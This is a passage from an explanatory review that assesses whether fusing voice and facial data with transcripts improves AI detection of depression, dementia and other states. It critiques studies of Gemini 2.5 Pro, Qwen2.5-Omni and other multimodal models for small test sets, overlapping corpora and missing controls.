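Fusion was about one point less accurate than text alone with boosted trees, well within the margin of error, but five to seven points less accurate with logistic regression. The face features were useless, and adding them to voice lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 30 points for both conditions. Boosted trees choose features one at a time, so they can mostly ignore the useless ones. The choice of classifier can therefore matter as much as the fusion method.

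The paper says that fusion handles noisy or missing inputs better, but it gives no scores from a test with added noise. Its evidence comes mainly from leaving out one modality at a time. A model using voice and face without text was 83% accurate for depression, but voice alone was just as accurate. A clinic could get the same protection against missing text by keeping a separate voice model for recordings it cannot transcribe, provided that model is good.

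The other claimed advantage is higher net benefit, which measures whether a model's decisions would do more good than harm:

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{TP}{N} - \frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

TP is the number of true positives, FP the number of false positives and N the number of people. The threshold pₜ is the probability of illness at which a clinician would act. A threshold of 20% means that finding one ill person is worth four unnecessary assessments, so each false positive offsets a quarter of a true positive.

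Suppose that 30 of 100 people are depressed, and a model flags 24 of them along with 16 people who are not depressed. Its net benefit at this threshold is 0.24 − 0.16 × 0.25, or 0.20. Assessing everyone would give 0.125, and assessing no one would give 0.

The paper reports that fusion had a higher net benefit than the single inputs over a wide range of thresholds, but it shows this as curves without confidence intervals, so the size and reliability of the advantage are unclear. It also reports a lower RMSE on depression for fusion (1.91) than for text (2.22). But given the spread of the severity scores, fusion's CCC of 0.761 would imply an RMSE of at least about 2.9 questionnaire points.

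The accuracies may be too high for every input because the two corpora overlap. If E-DAIC includes all the DAIC-WOZ interviews, at least 130 of the 405 records are duplicates. The researchers say they split the data by participant, but their published algorithm balances the folds by label without using participant IDs. Copies of the same interview could therefore have been in both the training and test data.

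### How to test whether voice or face helps

A convincing test of fusion needs four things:

1. A strong baseline. Compare fusion with the best single modality, chosen on development data and tuned as thoroughly as the fusion model.
2. A split by participant. Ishikawa and Duke apply this rule to every unit of data, including turns, questions and sessions. Anyone who pools corpora should also check for duplicate interviews.
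3. A paired confidence interval. Draw test participants at random with replacement, score both models on the same draw and record the difference. After 2,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences forms the interval. If it includes zero, the test has not established a gain.
4. A shuffled-modality control. Swap the voices between test participants, as in the SIGMA study, and score the fusion model again.

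If accuracy does not fall after shuffling the voices, any gain over text must come from something else. A single shuffle can mislead by chance, so it is better to average several. *MAESTRO* (2026), which predicts which speaker a listener is attending to from signals such as brain activity and gaze, averages 20 shuffles.

*Merit* (2026), another study of listeners' attention, explains that shuffling the labels breaks the link between every input and the answer. Even a model that used only the transcript would then fall to chance, so this test would not show whether a model uses the recordings. Replacing the recordings with zeros is less suitable than shuffling them, because the model never encountered such inputs in training. *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (2026) notes that shuffling the recordings keeps their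 overall distribution the same.

Voice and face data need to be shuffled separately to measure how much each contributes to accuracy. *Merit* gives an example in which brain activity alone contributes 0.40. Adding gaze raises the total contribution to 0.55, but the part from brain activity falls to 0.20. Shuffling brain activity and gaze together would show only the rise in the total, not the fall in brain activity's contribution.

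The control also cannot replace a comparison with the text-only model. Suppose that text alone is 74% accurate, fusion 75%, and fusion with shuffled voices 65%. The fusion model relies heavily on the voice, but adding the voice raised accuracy by only one point. To check whether that point comes from the voices, researchers could train a second fusion model on shuffled recordings. It would have the same size and training as the first but no useful information from the voice.

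## Do large multimodal models make use of voice and face?

Large multimodal models can use a speaker's voice, but they often rely on the words even when the face or voice contradicts them. Clinical tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-Omni give little evidence that sound and video improve the models' predictions.

Large multimodal models accept text, sound and images in a single network. Developers commonly start with a pretrained language model and add components that convert sound and images into a form it can process. A researcher can give the model a recorded interview and ask whether the person is depressed. The fusion methods described so far need labelled participants to learn what a voice or face indicates. A multimodal model that had already learned this from general data would need few labels or none, like a language model prompted with a transcript.

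### Gemini 2.5 Pro on E-DAIC

*Leveraging Audio and Text Modalities in Mental Health* prompted several models on E-DAIC without training them on the interviews. Gemini 2.5 Pro, no longer Google's newest model, had an F1 of 0.77 and a balanced accuracy of 77.8% when given both the transcript and the recording. The paper reports improvements of 3% over the transcript alone and 2.3% over the recording alone.

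A gain of three percentage points is too small to be reliable on this corpus. The 95% margin of error for a balanced accuracy of 77.8% would be about 5 points if the test covered all 275 participants, and about 11 points if it covered only the 56 in the official test set. Even a paired comparison would need about 870 people to detect a 3-point difference if the two versions disagreed on 10% of them.

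DeepSeek R1, which was given only text, did about as well as Gemini. Its balanced accuracy was 79.8% and its F1 was 0.75, one higher than Gemini's and the other lower.

The recording contains the participant's words as well as their voice, so Gemini's score from the recording alone is based on both. That score was less than one point above its score from the transcript. Researchers could separate the effect of voice from that of words by having a speech synthesiser read each transcript in the same neutral voice. If Gemini did better with the original recordings, the difference would come from how people spoke.

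### Qwen2.5-Omni on C-MIND

C-MIND should suit a multimodal model better, because small classifiers trained on its voice and video features did much better than those trained on transcripts. Chen and colleagues also prompted seven large models to diagnose its participants. Six received only the transcripts, while Qwen2.5-Omni received the sound and video as well.

They tried asking the models for a diagnosis directly, asking for step-by-step reasoning first, and adding guidance on how clinicians interpret each task. The table compares some of the results. Random guessing would score about 50%.

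| Model | Input | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, with clinical guidance | Transcript, voice and video | 46.4% |
| GPT-4o | Transcript of the interview | 50.5% |
| GPT-4o | Transcripts of the interview and word lists | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o, with clinical guidance | Transcripts of the interview and word lists | 60.5% |
| Trained classifier | Transcript | 68.2% |

Qwen2.5-Omni did no better than guessing and scored below most of the text-only models. Chen and colleagues conclude that general multimodal models need further training to use clinical signs in the voice and face well.

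The comparison does not isolate the effect of sound and video, because the text-only scores come from different models. Some of these models were also far larger. One version of Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, while Qwen2.5-Omni comes in versions with 3 and 7 billion. The C-MIND test set also has only 34 people, so the margin of error for a score near 50% is about 17 points, more than the gap between Qwen2.5-Omni and GPT-4o.

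The clinical guidance may not have helped Qwen2.5-Omni use the recordings either. The paper's summary of the guidance describes depressed people as negative, repetitive and short on detail, all features of what someone says. It does not mention slow speech, although depressed participants spoke at little more than half the speed of the controls.

The Qwen video features that worked well in the trained classifiers came from Qwen2.5-VL, a related model for images and video. Its pretraining had therefore produced features that a classifier could learn to use from about 100 labelled participants, even though Qwen2.5-Omni could not give useful answers when prompted. The two models differ in size, so a fairer test would train a classifier on Qwen2.5-Omni's own embeddings.

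### Using the embeddings for dementia

*Toward Generalizable Cognitive Impairment Detection with Speech-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took this approach to the picture descriptions in ADReSS and ADReSSo. Qwen2-Audio converted each recording into an embedding, Qwen3 did the same for an automatic transcript, and a classifier was trained on the two embeddings joined together. The large models served as encoders for early fusion and were not prompted for a diagnosis.

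The paper combines the two datasets, with 274 people for training and 119 for testing. The best accuracy was 92.4% (110 of the 119 people), with a 95% interval of roughly 86% to 96%. The paper reports that using both embeddings consistently did better than using either one alone.

The result supports using large models as encoders, with two complications. Qwen2-Audio's embedding can contain words as well as sound, so adding it may partly make up for errors in the automatic transcript. The researchers also removed silence before computing the sound embeddings. This partly protects against the background-noise shortcut in the Pitt recordings, but it also removes pauses, one of the most useful signs of dementia in speech.

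Overlap between ADReSS and ADReSSo could have raised the score. The paper describes them as distinct groups of speakers, but both come from the Pitt corpus, so someone in the ADReSS training set could also be in the ADReSSo test set. The same problem could affect the paper's other experiment, which trains on one dataset and tests on the other.

### A comparison with psychiatrists

The Polish news report *Psychiatra czy sztuczna inteligencja?* (Geekweek Interia, September 2026) described a system from UTHealth Houston and Yale that performs a mental status examination. In this examination, a psychiatrist systematically describes how a patient looks, behaves, speaks and thinks. The system combines Qwen3-Omni, a successor to Qwen2.5-Omni, with the researchers' own video analysis software.

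The patients were actors playing people with schizophrenia, obsessive-compulsive disorder or bipolar disorder of varying severity. The system and teams of psychiatrists rated them in ten areas, including mood, appearance, manner of speaking, delusions and suicidal thoughts. According to Geekweek Interia, the system's overall assessment was close to the psychiatrists', but the system misjudged appearance and subtle movements.

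These mistakes concern things that only the video shows. By contrast, patients usually reveal delusions, obsessions and suicidal thoughts by talking about them, so a model could rate those symptoms accurately from the words alone. *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment* (2026) argues that psychiatric diagnosis depends largely on symptoms that patients express in speech. If so, overall agreement with psychiatrists is weak evidence that a model uses the face or voice. Running the same system on transcripts alone would show how much the video added.

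Using actors also makes the task different from a real examination. Actors may show symptoms more clearly than patients do, and their faces may not show the reduced expression that comes with an illness or its medication.

### Different mistakes, but little gain from combining

Outside medicine, larger tests show more clearly what happens when a model receives both words and video. Pipal, Vogel and Wack (2026), in *What Does the Model See?*, tested six open-weight models on three sets of videos:

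- 603 German-language news videos from TikTok, which the models coded for features such as conflict and negative news
- 400 videos from the platform BitChute, half of them hateful
- 650 sitcom clips, half of them sarcastic

The models were Gemma 4 12B, Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-Omni, Qwen2.5-Omni, Nemotron-3 Nano Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5. Each coded the same videos from text, from 16 still images with the sound, and from both together. The text was an automatic transcript plus any writing on the screen, except for the sitcom clips, which had only the transcript.

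Models given both text and video rarely scored higher than they did with the better of the two alone. Across 36 combinations of model and task, the difference in macro-F1 ranged from −0.08 to +0.03, with a median of −0.003. Gemma 4 12B, for example, scored 0.80 on the news tasks from text, 0.75 from images and sound, and 0.75 from all three together. Its combined score matched that of the weaker input, so the model was not relying on the text alone.

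The two inputs led to different mistakes, so a better way of combining them could in principle help. Pipal and colleagues calculated that an oracle that always picked the correct prediction when the two disagreed would raise macro-F1 by 0.01 to 0.16 over the better input alone, with a median gain of 0.07.

The oracle gives an upper limit that no real model can be expected to reach. Suppose two models are each right 75% of the time and make independent mistakes. At least one of them is right 94% of the time, so an oracle would gain 19 points. But when the models disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so a real system could gain only if it had information beyond their yes-or-no answers, such as how confident each model was. Models must therefore make different mistakes for fusion to help, but this alone does not guarantee a gain.

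#### What does "using the audio" mean?

Pipal and colleagues also removed the sound from the version with images and sound, which lowered macro-F1 for hate by 0.10 to 0.21 in all six models. Macro-F1 for sarcasm fell by 0.16 for Gemma 4 E4B, 0.08 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.07 for Qwen2.5-Omni. But this version had no transcript of the clip being judged, so removing the sound also removed the spoken words, and the drops do not measure how much the models used tone of voice.

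Music provides a better test because a transcript leaves it out. Four models' scores for detecting music fell by 0.17 to 0.46 without the sound, so they were using more than words. The two Gemma models could not reliably detect music even with the sound. When the researchers asked directly whether 30-second clips contained music, the Gemma models detected it in at most 2% of them, although human coders had found music in 72% of the full videos. Yet both models transcribed English speech well, with a median word error rate of 11%.

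A model that accepts audio may therefore work mainly as a speech recogniser. When assessing depression, such a model would get the same information from a recording as from its transcript and would miss a flat or slow voice. Before reporting a benefit from audio, researchers should check that their model can detect something in the sound besides words.

### When the words are misleading

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder?*, tested models on clips in which the speaker's words and manner disagree. In one, someone says sarcastically that there is nowhere they would rather be. The models had to classify the speaker's sentiment as positive or negative.

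The main test contains 620 clips in which the words suggest a different sentiment from the true one. The researchers kept a clip only if most of four text-only language models misjudged the sentiment from the transcript and most of three human annotators judged it correctly from the full clip. In another 280 clips, the words match the true sentiment but an expression or gesture is misleading.

The prompted models were right on only 5.5% to 32.7% of the clips with misleading words, compared with 89.6% to 99.3% of those with misleading expressions. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Omni was right on 28.7% of the clips with misleading words, and the 3-billion-parameter version on 25.8%.

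Low scores are partly due to the researchers choosing clips that text-only models fail on. A high score would be weak evidence that a model uses voice and face, because reversing every answer from a text-only model gives 94.4% on these clips without any sound or video, but 0.7% on the clips with accurate words.

Testing the same model with and without the transcript is more informative. Three models first received the muted video, then the video with the transcript:

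| Model | Change in accuracy after adding the transcript |
|---|---|
| InternVL3-8B | −46.1 points |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −47.9 points |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | −53.1 points |

The models evidently got useful information from the faces and gestures, because many of their answers were correct until they also received the words. SIGMA failed differently on E-DAIC, where the face features alone predicted almost nothing. However, all the clips in this test had misleading words. On ordinary clips, adding a transcript would probably help more often than it hurt.

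These were fairly small open-weight models, and some have newer versions, including Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o 4.5. Wang and colleagues' results therefore may not apply to the strongest current models.

#### Where the words take over

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller system they trained themselves, which feeds features of the text, voice and face into a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. In ordinary sentiment datasets, they identified cases where the text suggested the wrong sentiment but the voice or face suggested the right one. With all three inputs, the system classified 17% to 59% of these cases correctly, depending on the dataset. Without the text, it classified 63% to 87% correctly.

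They then compared the system's internal state when it received all the inputs with its state when it received only text:

$$\rho_{\text{text}} = \cos\left(h_{\text{all}} - h_{\text{none}},\; h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{none}}\right)$$

Each h is the list of numbers at one layer from which the system forms its answer. Subtracting h for an input with no content removes what the prompt alone produces. A cosine of 1 means the two differences point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated.

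The cosine with the text-only state averaged 0.49 to 0.63 over the first two thirds of the layers and 0.68 to 0.81 over the last third, while the equivalent figure for the face fell. The state thus became more like the text-only state just before the system answered, but the cosine does not measure how much the text caused the answer.

Wang and colleagues suggest that text dominates because the language model had learned from text long before it received any sound or images. This would explain why pretraining can make up for a shortage of labels for words but not for voice and face. Larger language models, up to 1.7 billion parameters, did not solve the problem.

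Their remedy, CoVeR, trains the system to predict from each input separately. When the voice or face prediction disagrees with the text prediction on a training example, CoVeR does not train the combined answer on that example. This improved results slightly. Accuracy on the clips with misleading words rose from 58.8% to 61.7%, but answering "negative" every time would score 61.9%. Among the clips the system got right without text, adding text caused mistakes on 30.1%, down from 32.2%.

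For depression, the equivalent case is someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice. A model that relies only on the words would miss this person, but the mistake might not show up when the model is scored against PHQ-8 labels, because the PHQ-8 is also a self-report.

### When the words say almost nothing

*FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and models could tell if two speakers had met before, a task where the words are of little use. Half of the 96 pairs, chosen from a large collection of recorded conversations, already knew each other, and the rest were strangers. Every pair discussed an "either-or" question, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible, so the topic could not reveal the answer. People and models judged each pair from 20 seconds of text, sound, or video with sound.

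The researchers tested 26 models from seven companies, along with more than 90 people for each type of input. Between 25 and 35 people rated each clip.

| Accuracy | Text | Sound | Video with sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person | 49.9% | 56.3% | 60.9% |
| Majority vote of the raters | 51.0% | 63.5% | 71.9% |
| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

No model did significantly better than chance from text, but the best model judged 64 of the 96 pairs correctly from sound. This difference is good evidence that it used how people spoke, such as their tone, timing or laughter. It had no labelled examples of friends and strangers, so a large multimodal model can learn something in pretraining that it can apply to voices without further training.

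Human accuracy rose again when people could see the pair, but the best model's did not. Girard and colleagues conclude that current models use the voice but make too little use of visible behaviour.

Only three results, two from sound and one from video, were significantly above chance, and all came from Google's Gemini models. A Qwen audio model classified every pair as strangers, and Mistral's Voxtral classified every pair as familiar. With 96 pairs, the 95% interval for a score of 66.7% runs from about 57% to 75%. Choosing the best of many models also makes its score higher than it would be on new pairs. The best model did not differ significantly from the majority vote for any input.

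The best models also leaned heavily towards one answer. From sound, the top model identified 45 of the 48 pairs of strangers but only 19 of the 48 pairs who knew each other. Its ability to tell the groups apart was better than its accuracy suggests. Girard and colleagues measure this ability with d′, which compares how often a model says "stranger" for each group:

$$d' = z(\text{share of strangers called strangers}) - z(\text{share of familiar pairs called strangers})$$

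The function z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve. The best model had a d′ of 1.21 from sound, compared with 0.68 for the raters' majority vote. If both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread, the best possible accuracy is Φ(d′/2), which is 73% for the model. A few dozen labelled examples might be enough to find a better cut-off, much as Ishikawa and Duke used labels to set one for gpt-oss-120b's estimates of depression.

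Such an adjustment would not help a model that cannot distinguish the groups at all, which may have been Qwen2.5-Omni's problem on C-MIND. The words do little to distinguish the groups in that dataset too, so C-MIND would be a good clinical test for the newer Gemini models. Researchers could give the same model the transcript, the sound and the video separately and then together, using a few labelled participants to set the cut-off.
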